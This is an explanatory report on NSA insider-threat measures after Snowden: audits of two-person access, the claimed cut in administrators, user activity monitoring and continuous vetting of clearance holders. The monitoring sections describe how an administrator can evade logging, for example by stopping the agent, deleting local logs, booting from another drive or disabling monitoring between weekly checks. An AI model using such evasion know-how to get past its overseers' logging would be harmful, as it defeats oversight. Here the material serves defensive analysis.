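The Department of Defense Inspector General judged in 2016 that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person access control. At the sites the auditors visited, staff followed consistent processes for authorizing people to enter the machine rooms, but there were unlocked racks inside the rooms in Texas, in Utah and at the North Carolina laboratory, where the NSA is a tenant. When a rack is unlocked, the control depends entirely on whether the second person is paying attention. The auditors also found no guidance on managing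 keys and too little oversight of the people and equipment in the rooms.

The agency had begun rolling out two-stage authentication to the administrators it considered the highest risk, but had not finished doing so even for this group. Officials said they had used no formal process or criteria to decide which members of one class of privileged users to include first. Their plan to expand the control still left out some system and network administrators.

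The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2018) released its first unclassified semiannual report on July 25, 2018, covering the six months to March. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds*, the agency had not properly implemented two-person access for data centers and equipment rooms, so the report listed it among its significant outstanding recommendations. The inspector general had 699 open recommendations, 76 per cent of them overdue, though many probably had nothing to do with computer security.

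Defense One reported the same finding in July 2019. The NSA Office of the Inspector General still listed it in September 2021, under the heading "Secure the Net / Secure the Enterprise / Insider Threat", and again in March 2022. The last report to include it covers the period ending September 30, 2022, more than nine years after Alexander said the server rooms were locked.

The last three of those reports use identical wording. The machine rooms may not have changed, or the inspectors may have reused a standard sentence while the agency fixed some sites and they found faults at others. The inspectors reported "many instances of noncompliance" with security rules in general but did not say how many rooms were involved. Their finding shows that the problem persisted somewhere, but not that two-person access had failed across the agency.

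According to site inspections published in 2022, the NSA office attached to the military command that defends North America had unsecured equipment racks and staff acting as unofficial managers of the equipment space. Inspectors also reported a "lack of data center security" at the NSA's office with US Special Operations Command. Both findings resemble what the Pentagon's auditors had seen at other sites six years earlier.

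The same reports repeatedly found that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. That failure is more about harmful software coming in than documents going out, but a separate audit of removable media did cover exports. The NSA told the inspector general that it had put technical and administrative controls in place and was improving them. The inspector general's office scheduled a review of the improvements for December 2021 and later moved it to September 2022. At the end of that month, the office was still testing what the agency had done.

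None of these public summaries mentions whether a second person attends each transfer. There is evidence about the two-person rule for doors and racks, but almost none about the rule for transfers, which the House committee expected to stop another Snowden.

### Numbers without names

The next report, which covers October 2022 to March 2023, omits the finding and the whole section describing significant outstanding recommendations. The NSA Office of the Inspector General replaced that section with a table listing a date, report number and recommendation number for each open item. The format probably changed because Congress revised the reporting rules for inspectors general in December 2022, so the omission is not evidence that the NSA had solved the problem.

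The totals do show that the agency was closing recommendations of some kind.

| Position at the end of | Two-person finding | Open recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Named | 699 |
| September 2021 | Named | 764 |
| March 2022 | Named | 677 |
| September 2022 | Named | 561 |
| March 2024 | Numbers only | 261 |
| September 2025 | Numbers only | 258 |

The figures for March 2024 and September 2025 come from reports in the new format, and the inspector general's office may have changed its counting method by then. If the method stayed the same, the NSA cleared more than half of its backlog in the eighteen months after the finding last appeared. The two-person recommendations could easily have been among those it closed.

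A few entries can be identified by their dates. In their passage on machine rooms, the Pentagon's auditors cited an audit of server security that the NSA's inspector general had issued on June 19, 2015. The numbered lists for March 2023 and March 2024 both include one open recommendation from an audit of that date, almost certainly the same audit. The recommendation is missing from the September 2025 list, so the inspector general's office had presumably closed it by then, about a decade after making it. There is no public record of whether it concerned locks, logins or something else.

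This method does not work for the two-person finding. The finding summarized what inspectors had seen at many sites, so it probably never had a single recommendation number. To learn whether the NSA has fixed the problem, a reader would need to know which site-level recommendations correspond to the finding and check that none of them is still listed. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask for that information, but the public lists up to September 2025 don't contain it. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026), released on May 29, 2026, can't settle the question either if it keeps the same format.

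Other evidence from 2025 is too general to settle the matter. An outside accounting firm tested the NSA's information security program up to May 31 of that year and rated it below the government's standard for "effective". The firm made 13 findings, which it traced to managers not consistently enforcing the agency's security policies. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's summary of the findings does not mention machine rooms. The same report gives the general aim of a joint inspection of NSA Hawaii, where Snowden had worked, but none of the results.

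## Did the NSA cut its system administrators by 90 per cent?

On August 8, 2013, General Alexander told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the NSA was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent", though "not fast enough". The agency had about 1,000 at the time, so roughly 100 would remain. Within the previous two months, he had announced two-person control, which requires more administrators. He argued that the agency had been using people to transfer data and secure networks, which machines "are probably better at doing", according to the Reuters report in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013).

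No public record shows that the NSA made this cut. The auditors who examined its staffing in 2016 counted everyone with privileged access, a wider group than system administrators. The NSA had revoked privileged access for some of that group in the summer of 2013, but the number of people with it then rose until at least May 2016.

### A plan older than the leaks

Alexander had wanted to centralize government computing for years. In March 2011 he told a House subcommittee that he meant to move the Defense Department's programs and data off thousands of desktop computers, which staff had to secure separately, and into a "cloud", a pool of servers that software manages as one system. He was speaking as head of US Cyber Command, which he ran alongside the NSA. According to Federal News Network's *Cyber Command, NSA tout benefits of cloud computing* (2011), he conceded the design might look vulnerable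 to insiders but was convinced its controls would stop people from seeing data they did not need. The NSA had already chosen the cloud as its "repository of choice" in 2010, according to Government Executive's *Managing The Deluge* (2014).

The leaks changed the pace of the plan more than its content. The NSA said it had begun automating system administrators' work before the Snowden leaks and had since sped up the effort. Lonny Anderson, the agency's technology director, made the same point in *Committed to Cloud Computing*, an article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications staff.

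Alexander set no firm deadline, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come "in coming years". The NSA did not immediately reply when a trade publication asked whether the administrators would lose their jobs or move to other work, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013). Most of the 1,000 were contractors, as Alexander had told Congress in June (The Washington Times, 2013). That would have made a large cut easier, because an agency can let a contract lapse without dismissing its own employees.

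### How software replaces an administrator

Suppose 500 servers need a security fix. An administrator who does the work by hand logs in to each one with full rights, and while he is there he can usually read or copy whatever it holds. The NSA has not published the design of its own system, but automated administration commonly works like this:

1. An engineer edits a file that describes how the servers should be set up, including their software, their accounts and who may read what.
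2. A colleague reads the change and approves it.
3. A control program, which has administrator rights on every server, sends out the new description.
4. Each server compares its settings with the description, corrects any difference and logs the change.

Nobody has to log in to the servers, and the engineer never needs to see the documents on them. A similar program can move files between servers on a schedule. This part of Alexander's plan was well suited to the breach, because Snowden's job of moving files gave him an excuse for handling so many. If a program had done that work, a person copying documents in bulk would have looked much more suspicious.

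But engineers still have to write and maintain the automation, and one of them could open an account on every server with a single edit, whereas an administrator working by hand can misuse only the machines assigned to him. If Snowden's memoir is right about Heartbeat, the NSA had already automated some of the copying and had trusted Snowden to run it.

Anderson admitted in Defense One's *How the NSA Is Using the Cloud To Thwart the Next Snowden* (2015) that the cloud, which pools the agency's data, "potentially gives insiders the opportunity to steal more". He said the agency tagged every piece of data and every user, so the system showed people only what their tags allowed. It would also alert security staff when someone pulled out a lot of data, whereas staff had to review the older systems' logs by hand. "It would have prevented what Mr. Snowden did," Anderson said.

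That claim is doubtful. The NSA built its cloud mainly for the intelligence it collects, and Snowden mostly took documents about the agency's programs from its internal website. Anderson himself had told AFCEA that, as far as the agency knew, none of the published material came from the cloud. Snowden was also cleared to see most of what he took, so the tags would have stopped him only if they limited access much more narrowly than his clearance did. An alert for bulk copying could have caught him, but only if the NSA had put its internal documents under the same system.

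The move to the cloud did go ahead. By April 2015 the agency had moved users off three of its biggest older repositories and planned to destroy the servers, which would have removed some administrative work for good. According to Defense One's *NSA ‘Systematically Moving’ All Its Data to The Cloud* (2018), its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, said in June 2018 that "almost all" of the NSA's mission now ran in the cloud, but he did not say how many administrators ran it.

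### Jobs, accounts and rights

An agency can employ fewer people to run its computers. It can also close administrator accounts, many of which may belong to people with other jobs, such as software developers who needed extra access for one project and kept it. Or it can keep the people and their accounts but limit what each account can do, for example by restricting it to one group of servers.

Any of these cuts can happen without the others. An administrator who moves to a new job may keep his old account, and 100 administrators may end up with all the rights that 1,000 used to share. Alexander spoke of administrators, which most listeners took to mean jobs, but the measures that the Department of Defense Inspector General examined in 2016 dealt with accounts and rights.

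The auditors judged the work on access rights a success. In December 2014 the NSA completed its Enterprise Administration Model, which arranged privileged users in a pyramid of tiers and tied each person's access to their assigned tasks. Most of the definitions are redacted, but the report's glossary describes some of the roles. Network administrators maintain the networks, and "limited administrators" use their privileges only on standalone systems. A January 2016 policy defined the levels of access and the process for granting them.

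A tiered model reduces the damage that one dishonest person can do, even if the number of administrators stays the same. It is unclear how much the NSA's model limited that damage. The legible passages describe auditors checking that the model had tiers and that the policy defined them. They don't show whether the auditors tested what an account in each tier could reach.

The NSA had also removed privileged access from users who did not need it. The auditors accepted this too and wrote that the agency had based the removals on the tiered model. But the NSA recorded the removals as complete in August 2013, sixteen months before it finished the model. The tiers followed requirements from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, so staff may have worked from those requirements or from an early draft of the model.

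### A reduction from an unknown number

The auditors were much more critical of the NSA's separate promise to reduce the number of privileged users. In June 2013 the agency gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure for these users, taken from a spreadsheet that staff kept by hand. When the auditors asked for the spreadsheet, the NSA no longer had it. The agency also could not support its next estimate or explain its target.

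Between July and September 2013 the NSA withdrew privileged access from a group of users and told them to apply by email to get it back. The deputy chief information officer said the agency had picked them arbitrarily, but had considered each person's justification before restoring access. Officials described this as a "zero-based" approach, in which everybody starts with no access and has to justify what they get. The NSA never applied it to the remaining privileged users, who kept their access.

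The exercise did give the agency its first usable count of privileged users. The NSA then reported the difference between its earlier estimate and that count as a reduction, but in the auditors' view the count should have been the starting point for one. The auditors reviewed internal emails with statistics from March 2014 onward and found "a continued and consistent increase" in privileged users once people began to reapply.

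The NSA handled its data transfer agents in much the same way. Its old list was corrupted, leaving only an estimate of their number, which officials admitted they could not substantiate. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted the role to apply, a more thorough exercise than the one for privileged users. By March it had received fewer applications than it had estimated agents, so it declared that it had reduced their number. Approvals rose steadily over the following year.

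The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the NSA had designed this exercise to overhaul the process and vet everyone who held the role, not to reduce the number of agents. That was a sensible aim, since an agency has to know who holds a role before it can supervise them. But the NSA had called the initiative a reduction and reported it to its own leaders as one.

Motherboard suggested that the records were missing because either the NSA was hiding how many people had Snowden's kind of access or an adversary had destroyed the lists to conceal who else might be stealing files. It thought the agency's later conduct gave some support to the first explanation. Carelessness seems more likely than either, because staff had kept both lists by hand and the list of data transfer agents became corrupted before the breach, when the NSA had no scandal to cover up. But the audit does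 not explain how the spreadsheet disappeared, so sabotage remains possible.

The numbers may have grown for reasons other than laxity. The agency was storing data in both its old systems and its new cloud, and may have needed more people to run them. A user could also hold two types of data transfer authority and be counted twice. But the NSA had not worked out how many privileged users or data transfer agents it needed, so it could not show that the extra ones were necessary.

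### Is there a later figure?

These findings don't show whether the NSA cut administrator jobs by 90 per cent, because administrators are only some of its privileged users. Suppose an agency with 1,000 administrators and 2,000 other privileged users cuts the administrators to 100 and gives 1,200 developers rights over its new automated system. It has kept a promise like Alexander's, but its privileged users have increased from 3,000 to 3,300. The auditors examined the NSA's count of administrators, but that figure is redacted in the published report.

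The only later official figure to emerge is a 30 per cent cut in the number of people with privileged access. Anderson gave it in an interview toward the end of 2013, according to the *Foreign Policy* article that SBS republished. He was probably describing the same purge that the auditors later examined. The NSA could not document how many privileged users it had before the purge, so it could not have calculated a reliable percentage.

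Anderson's comments to AFCEA suggest that this cut affected few administrator jobs. He said the agency had reduced its list of privileged users to people who were really doing administrators' work. If so, most of those who lost access were not administrators. In the December 2013 interview that VOA carried, Ledgett did not say how many administrators were left either.

Alexander retired in March 2014, and no NSA official seems to have publicly reported on his target since then. The agency may have cut many contractors as it closed its old repositories. But a 90 per cent cut would have been a striking success, and the NSA's 2016 reply to the auditors would have been a natural place to mention it. In the legible parts of that reply, the agency instead stresses how much it depends on "knowledgeable people" to administer its systems.

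### Would fewer administrators make the NSA safer?

In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier supported the goal, arguing that the best defense is to limit how many trusted people an organization needs. If each administrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dishonest, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of having at least one dishonest administrator from 63 per cent to less than 10 per cent. A smaller group is also easier to vet and monitor, and gives outsiders fewer powerful passwords to steal.

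The calculation changes if the remaining administrators gain more access. If each of the 100 can reach ten times as many systems as before, the agency can expect a tenth as many thieves, but each could take ten times as much, so the average loss is the same. Alan Kessler, who ran the data security company Vormetric, made a similar objection, telling Dark Reading that what matters is what administrators can do, "because it only takes one". He wanted to keep them from reading sensitive data at all. The tiered model follows the same reasoning. It is a better response to Snowden than cutting staff because it would still help if the dishonest administrator kept his job.

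Schneier also doubted that the NSA could do without so many people. Two weeks before that essay, he asked in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013) whether any administrator thought 90 per cent of the job could be automated. The two posts are compatible, since an agency can want fewer trusted people and still need most of the ones it has. Alexander's cut would have left one administrator for every 400 NSA employees, based on the headcount in Nextgov's *The Staggering Power of NSA Systems Administrators* (2013).

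Cloud companies run huge numbers of servers with small teams, but their machines are mostly alike. Some of the NSA's systems were decades old, and each kind needed someone who understood it. The agency's systems have still needed upkeep since it moved to the cloud. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* that NSANet, the agency's classified network, went down in November 2026, possibly because of a series of software upgrades.

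A large cut also sends away people who know the agency's networks and weaknesses in detail, and they keep that knowledge after the agency closes their accounts. The journalist Kevin Poulsen joked that the NSA would turn 90 per cent of its administrators into "disgruntled former employees". Administrators are also slow to replace. *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) reports that the NSA has been trying to bring back former employees during a broader overhaul, although nothing connects that effort to the cuts of 2013.

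The cut also conflicted with the two-person rule. NPR's *Edward Snowden's Leaks Were Masked by Job Duties* (2013) quoted Anderson as saying of privileged users that September, "you're not going to do anything alone". The following year he described the procedure to NPR's Welna. An administrator would enter the room with a colleague, get the key to the rack from someone else, and call another person before changing the operating software. Anderson conceded that the NSA lacked the staff for people to watch one another continuously, and said that trying to do so would "bring the agency to its knees".

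With 100 administrators, the agency would have struggled to provide even one partner. If it spread them evenly across its headquarters, its centers in Texas, Georgia, Hawaii and Colorado, and its data center in Utah, each site would have about 17. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and training, so only three administrators would be on duty at a time. A dishonest one would have two possible partners and would soon learn which was less careful, so the agency could not usefully assign partners at random.

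Automation can ease this conflict. If a second person reviews a change before the control program sends it to 500 servers, one review replaces 500 supervised visits, and the reviewer can work at another site. Someone still has to visit the server when a disk fails, but a guard or technician without administrator rights could accompany them. The NSA would have needed to build such a system, and limit the rights of the people who ran it, before it could safely do without most of its administrators. In the summer of 2013 it started by taking access away, while its tiered model was unfinished and its old repositories were still running. This may be one reason the number of privileged users went back up.

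## Can the NSA see what its administrators do?

The NSA said it lacked the staff to have people watch each other continuously, but some of this monitoring can be done with software. User activity monitoring means recording and analyzing what an identified person does on a computer or network. Typically, a small program on each machine records logins, commands and copied files and sends this data to a central server, where software and analysts check it for signs of misuse.

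System administrators are difficult to watch with monitoring programs because installing and repairing those programs is part of their job. An ordinary user usually can't switch the program off, but an administrator can often stop it, set it to ignore a folder, or block its messages with the machine's own firewall. If the machine keeps its own logs, he can delete the lines about him. He can also start the computer from another drive so that the monitoring program never runs.

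Snowden may not have needed any of these tricks, because he probably worked where the NSA's logging did not reach.

The Department of Defense Inspector General found in 2016 that the NSA had not fully implemented technology to oversee its privileged users. Most of the explanation is redacted, so the number of unmonitored users is unknown. The NSA apparently replied that it had already satisfied the recommendation to extend monitoring to every administrator, and the auditors asked it to reconsider. Commenting on the audit in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier wrote that he "had assumed the NSA did more".

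The NSA launched a broader campaign, Secure the Enterprise, in the summer of 2015. In its reply to the DoD Office of Inspector General's 2017 audit, the agency said it wanted to ensure that "no system administrator can take actions without being observed" and that none could cover their tracks. It also meant to capture every security-relevant event on its top secret, secret and unclassified computers and networks.

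To meet that standard, the NSA would need a complete list of devices, a way to trace every action to a named person, records that administrators can't change, analysis that picks out unusual actions, and someone to follow up on them.

### Finding every machine

An agency that doesn't know which computers it owns will overestimate how much it monitors. Suppose it has 1,000 computers on its list and receives records from 950 of them. Its coverage appears to be 95 per cent, but if it has forgotten another 200 machines that send no records, the true figure is 79 per cent. A dishonest administrator would prefer to work on a forgotten machine, and is more likely than most people to know where to find one.

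The NSA had this problem because different directorates ran their own networks until August 2016, and no one kept an authoritative list of its enclaves. Its documents also defined "enclave" in different ways. The agency told the auditors that the differences had "no practical significance" because its security measures applied to every network. That defense is weak because staff can't enforce those measures on a network they don't know about.

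After the chief information officer took charge of every network, the NSA adopted a single definition of an enclave, broad enough to include its main top secret network. It drafted a list by asking each part of the agency which enclaves it had, then sent teams to find the rest. Whenever the teams found another enclave, a senior manager and the chief information officer had to give written approval for it to remain. The NSA expected to have located every enclave by the end of 2017. It also planned to update its procedures for disconnecting devices that did not comply.

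The teams relied partly on system administrators to tell them about enclaves, so a dishonest administrator could have failed to report his own. The NSA also inspected its networks, which gave it some independent evidence. The auditors recommended an automated tool to identify every connected device and verify that it followed security policy. Such a tool can find a forgotten server that sends traffic, but finding a computer that never connects requires a physical search.

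### A name behind every action

A log entry shows which account did something, but several administrators may share that account. If Snowden did use the electronic identities of senior officials, the logs would have shown those officials opening the files.

The usual remedy is to give each administrator a personal account for privileged work and to require two-stage authentication. Some systems still need a shared account, such as the one built into a server for emergencies. A password vault can release the shared account's password to one named person at a time and change it afterward.

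Managers also need to know who is supposed to have these accounts. Each computer can list its own privileged accounts, so a reader of Schneier's post couldn't see why the NSA had relied on a spreadsheet. But someone still has to combine the lists, match the accounts to people, and include any forgotten machines. Another reader, who claimed to work for a defense contractor, said his company could name the administrators of each system at any time.

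By early 2016, the NSA had made some progress toward seeing what its administrators do. It gave the Department of Defense Inspector General a list of its privileged users, and the auditors considered the agency's data reliable enough to show a user's level of access.

### Records that an administrator can't change

An administrator can't hide what he did by wiping a computer's logs if the computer has already sent copies to a server that other people run and on which he has no rights. The people who run that server need monitoring too, preferably by staff who don't report to the same manager.

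The server can make tampering easier to detect by chaining the records. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each new record and the previous record's hash. Changing an old record changes its hash and every hash after it. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere else can recalculate the chain and see that its last hash no longer matches the copy.

A chain protects only the records that arrive, so an agency also has to notice when a computer stops sending them. In 2017 the auditors told the NSA to identify every desktop computer on its network, decide how to monitor those it wasn't monitoring, and test periodically that the monitoring tool was working. Some of the agency's desktops evidently still had no working monitoring four years after Snowden exploited a gap in desktop logging.

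The NSA replied that it had built a tool to identify which of the computers that should have had monitoring actually had it. The tool sent weekly notices about those that did not, and the agency gave guidance on how to fix them. The NSA tested the notices in August 2017 and introduced them fully that September.

Weekly notices are a good way to find computers where the software has failed or was never installed. They are less useful against someone who switches it off on purpose. Snowden wrote that a memory card could take eight hours to fill. At that rate, an administrator could disable the monitoring on Monday, fill several cards, and restore it by Friday. If the tool checks only whether a computer is sending records that day, it will miss the gap. The NSA's published reply does not describe how the tool treats such gaps or who receives the notices.

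Standalone enclaves are even harder to monitor because they have no connection for sending logs elsewhere. Someone has to collect the logs by hand, and until then the local administrator can still access them.

The auditors were especially concerned about one enclave, whose name is redacted. They told the NSA to act immediately to secure it, including by identifying its devices and monitoring its users. The agency had been studying ways to protect its most sensitive systems since October 2016. For this enclave, it planned to remove unnecessary copies of data and to prevent people with physical access to the equipment from also administering it. That would make it harder for an administrator to get around monitoring by starting a server from his own drive. But the NSA promised to monitor user activity there only "where technically feasible", which falls short of its aim that no administrator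 could act unobserved.

### Checklists, verifiers and a dashboard

Under Secure the Net, officials had declared initiatives complete without saying how they knew. The NSA used a stricter method for Secure the Enterprise, and applied it to the remaining work from the older campaign too:

1. The agency wrote a checklist of technical measures that every network and enclave had to have. For each item, it also wrote a "playbook" of approved ways to carry it out.
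2. The chief information officer divided the agency's work into four groups and put one leader in charge of each. Twelve verification teams helped the people who ran the enclaves.
3. A designated verifier checked each item, using a written procedure. Any exception needed formal approval.
4. A dashboard showed what percentage of each enclave complied with each item, using automatic feeds where possible and periodic manual checks elsewhere.
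5. The chief information officer received a briefing on progress every week, and the director at least once a month.

This was an improvement because managers could see which measures each enclave lacked, and an official could no longer finish an initiative just by reporting it done. The NSA also planned to run frequent random checks once the measures were in place.

The verification teams were not fully independent. They also helped people put the measures in place, so they had some interest in finding that the work had succeeded. The chief information officer, who was responsible for both carrying out the campaign and the dashboard that measured it, also had competing interests. Outside auditors could correct for this by choosing a few computers themselves and testing whether the dashboard was right about them.

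A percentage also doesn't show how important the gaps are. An enclave with 99 per cent coverage might be missing only a broken printer or the server that holds its most valuable files.

The auditors accepted the NSA's plans for listing its enclaves and for checking that devices had the right settings. For reasons that are redacted, they classed the recommendation on desktop monitoring as unresolved, even though the agency had agreed with it and described its weekly notices.

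### Too many alerts

The NSA also had to work out which of the recorded acts were suspicious. It planned to register every subnet, or section of a network, and establish what normal traffic looked like so it could detect unusual activity. It had completed an initial effort on its main top secret network under Secure the Net, but later leaks had shown that the enclaves needed the same work. The agency expected its methods for identifying "what is anomalous on our networks" to keep improving.

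Administrators often do things that look anomalous. They log in at night, open other people's folders and move huge numbers of files. If software monitors 1,000 administrators for 250 working days a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of their honest days, it would produce about 2,500 false alerts a year, or ten every working day.

Now suppose one administrator steals files on 50 days and the software flags half of those days. Analysts will get about 25 genuine alerts among the 2,500 false ones. If they dismiss 95 per cent of the genuine alerts as routine work, he has a 2.5 per cent chance of being caught on any one day and a 72 per cent chance over the 50 days. If he takes everything in two days, the chance is 5 per cent.

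On these invented figures, monitoring works much better against a slow theft like Snowden's, which lasted about nine months, than against a quick one. But the calculation assumes that analysts judge each alert independently. A colleague asked Snowden why his network drive was so full and accepted a plausible answer. An analyst who did the same might ignore every later alert about Snowden.

An agency can reduce false alerts by comparing administrators' actions with their assigned tasks. If a work order covers moving 5,000 files from one server to another, the software can ignore that transfer but flag a second copy sent to a desktop computer. This might have exposed Snowden, whose duties involved handling many files but did not require copying them to a spare machine.

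Security staff can also plant decoys, which are documents that nobody has a reason to open, and investigate anyone who opens one. One of Schneier's readers recommended decoys but warned that they take skill and constant attention to run well. They would probably catch someone scraping files indiscriminately more easily than someone looking for a particular file. They also work badly if the administrators who maintain the system know where the decoys are.

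### The dispute over exit inspections

Searches at the door can catch people the monitoring misses. The DoD Office of Inspector General had reported a drop in the NSA's random entrance inspections, which also took place at exits. The NSA replied that the office had not counted contract guards' checks in NSA lobbies, and that exit inspections had increased overall.

Both sides could be right. The auditors' table covered the Washington-area headquarters from June 2014 to May 2017, while the NSA referred to inspections across the whole agency. The NSA also said that the lobby checks did not use metal detectors, which implies that the random entrance inspections did. If so, the agency was doing more searches overall but fewer of the more thorough ones.

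The auditors recommended that the NSA identify its most sensitive enclaves and the places where data transfer agents worked, and calculate what enhanced inspections would cost at every site. Until it had the money for every site, it was to run the inspections continuously at the riskiest ones. Including the places where data transfer agents work makes sense because people there have a legitimate reason to handle removable media, so a guard is less likely to question it. The NSA agreed and said it was already funding continuous inspections at some locations, but the number is redacted.

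### Did the NSA meet its 2018 target?

The NSA does not appear to have announced whether it carried out the auditors' recommendations by its deadline of June 2018. The inspector general's report that Nextgov covered that July cannot show whether the agency met the deadline, because it describes only the period up to March.

Later findings suggest that at least part of the work was late. In 2019, a year after the deadline, the NSA's inspector general faulted security plans, which describe each system's protections, so the agency's records of its own defenses were still unreliable in places. The inspector general also continued to list two-person access to machine rooms as a problem until 2022.

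Neither finding shows how well the NSA was monitoring its administrators. The DoD Office of Inspector General called its 2017 audit the second in a series, but no third report seems to be public. If the NSA built the dashboard it described, its managers can look up the monitoring coverage of every enclave, but the agency does not seem to have published any of those percentages.

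## What is continuous evaluation, and what can it catch?

User activity monitoring covers what people do on an agency's computers, while continuous evaluation uses records of such things as arrests, debts and foreign travel to check on other parts of their lives. One of the NSA's Secure the Net initiatives was to move toward continuous evaluation, and the wider government has since extended it to millions of people.

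The two methods catch different people. A record check will probably flag an administrator who has stopped paying his mortgage, even if he has never misused his access, but it will not flag one who copies a million files and pays his bills.

### The gap between investigations

Under the older system, an applicant for a clearance filled in a long questionnaire about relatives, jobs, travel, debts and trouble with the police. Investigators compared the answers with records and interviewed people who knew the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then weighed the results and granted or refused the clearance. The government repeated the investigation every five years for a top secret clearance and every ten years for a secret one.

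Between investigations, security officers depended largely on what people reported about themselves and each other. If police arrested someone with a top secret clearance at a random point in the cycle, the next investigation was two and a half years away on average. For a secret clearance, the average wait was five years. Backlogs made these waits longer, with about 725,000 cases pending in April 2018, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

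On September 16, 2013, three months after Snowden's disclosures began, a contractor named Aaron Alexis shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had held a secret clearance since 2008. Texas police had arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his ceiling, but his next reinvestigation was still years away.

The same company, U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), had done both men's background checks (IRE's *Company Behind Snowden Vetting Did Check on D.C. Shooter*). It performed about 700,000 checks a year. Truthdig's *Shortcuts Seen at Background Check Firms*, which summarizes reporting by *The New York Times*, describes a practice called "flushing", in which, to meet revenue goals, managers approved investigations without reviewing their quality. In June 2013 the inspector general of the government's personnel office had told a Senate hearing that oversight of background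 checks was "alarmingly insufficient" (The Week's *Edward Snowden and America's security-clearance vetting problem*).

Congress therefore had to deal with both the gaps between investigations and the hurried investigations themselves. Continuous evaluation can shorten the gaps, but it does not improve a hurried investigation.

### From a record to a decision

The legal basis for continuous evaluation predates the leaks. A 2008 executive order made people with clearances subject to it, and the Pentagon piloted automated checks before 2013. In January 2018, the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy as Security Executive Agent, issued detailed rules for the whole government in a directive known as SEAD 6 (Security Executive Agent, 2018). The directive covers contractors as well as employees, but exempts the president, members of Congress and federal judges.

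The process has five steps:

1. The agency that sponsors a person's clearance enrolls him in a checking system. It can run its own system or use another agency's, and it must tell staff about the checks in their security training.
2. Software searches government and commercial databases for new records about him, including criminal, financial and travel records.
3. The software applies "business rules" that determine which records matter enough to report. One late payment might fall below the threshold, while an arrest would produce an alert.
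4. Staff check that the record concerns the right person and is relevant to a clearance. If it could disqualify him, they investigate further.
5. An adjudicator decides whether he keeps the clearance. If he loses it, he can ask for a review.

Software does the searching, but people must judge what it finds, so the number of alerts determines how many staff an agency needs. SEAD 6 also directs agencies to share relevant findings about a person with their insider threat officials, who may know what that person has been doing on the network.

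Agencies now receive some records without searching for them. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, notifies an agency when police submit an enrolled person's fingerprints. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is the Pentagon body that carries out about 95 per cent of the government's background investigations. In February 2026 it extended Rap Back from a pilot group to the wider contractor workforce (DCSA, 2026).

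### From supplement to replacement

SEAD 6 described continuous evaluation as a supplement to periodic reinvestigations. Soon afterward, in March 2018, the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials responsible for clearance reform, launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a program to replace the reinvestigations with "continuous vetting." Continuous vetting combines the automated checks with information from the person's own agency and some investigative work done on a schedule or after a particular event.

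The government committed to continuous evaluation before it knew how to judge the results. In late 2017, GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had not settled how it would monitor or measure it, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Edwards (2017) reported in *DoD to Use NCSC Continuous Evaluation System to Vet Security Clearance Holders* that the Pentagon was already preparing to use ODNI's system that November.

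Continuous vetting has now nearly replaced periodic reinvestigations. In December 2024 the government's personnel office published a final rule extending continuous vetting to more federal employees and contractors, Defense One reported. In May 2026 DCSA announced that contractors with clearances no longer needed periodic reinvestigations. They submit a questionnaire every five years instead. At the end of June DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations to other agencies too, with a few exceptions. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025, but only 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

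### How many people, and how many alerts?

By the end of June 2026, agencies had enrolled 78 per cent of the people they vet, up from 72 per cent nine months earlier. The council had reported by January 2025 that everyone in a national security position was enrolled. Most of the recent work concerns "public trust" staff, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Agencies were due to enrol all of them by September 2025 but had enrolled only 54 per cent by June 2026. The council rated its progress on managing risk "Poor" and now aims to cover the entire workforce by September 2028.

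People can be enrolled without being checked. GAO noted in 2025 that DCSA's director had confirmed the agency was not yet continuously vetting all enrolled public trust staff.

DCSA's own service appears to cover between 3.8 and 3.9 million people. An official told an advisory committee in September 2026 that about a quarter of them were contractors. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) gives the number of contractors as 948,000, while ClearanceJobs gives 984,000. One of them probably transposed two digits, but the total falls in the same range either way. None of these figures list the NSA's staff separately.

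The number of alerts has grown much faster than the staff available to handle them. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress for GAO, Czyz (2026) said alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide for people with clearances, calculates that in the last quarter of 2025 every hundred enrolled people produced about 1.13 alerts that were new to the government and called for action. It also says the volume of alerts had begun to fall.

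The number of alerts waiting for a fuller investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

The Department of Homeland Security reported more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It classed 92 per cent as low risk, 6 per cent as medium and 2 per cent as high. Its total is several times larger than the earlier figure for the whole government, so the department is almost certainly counting something broader, perhaps every record its software returns. Even so, it classed about 10,000 alerts as high risk in the quarter.

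### Sooner, but how much safer?

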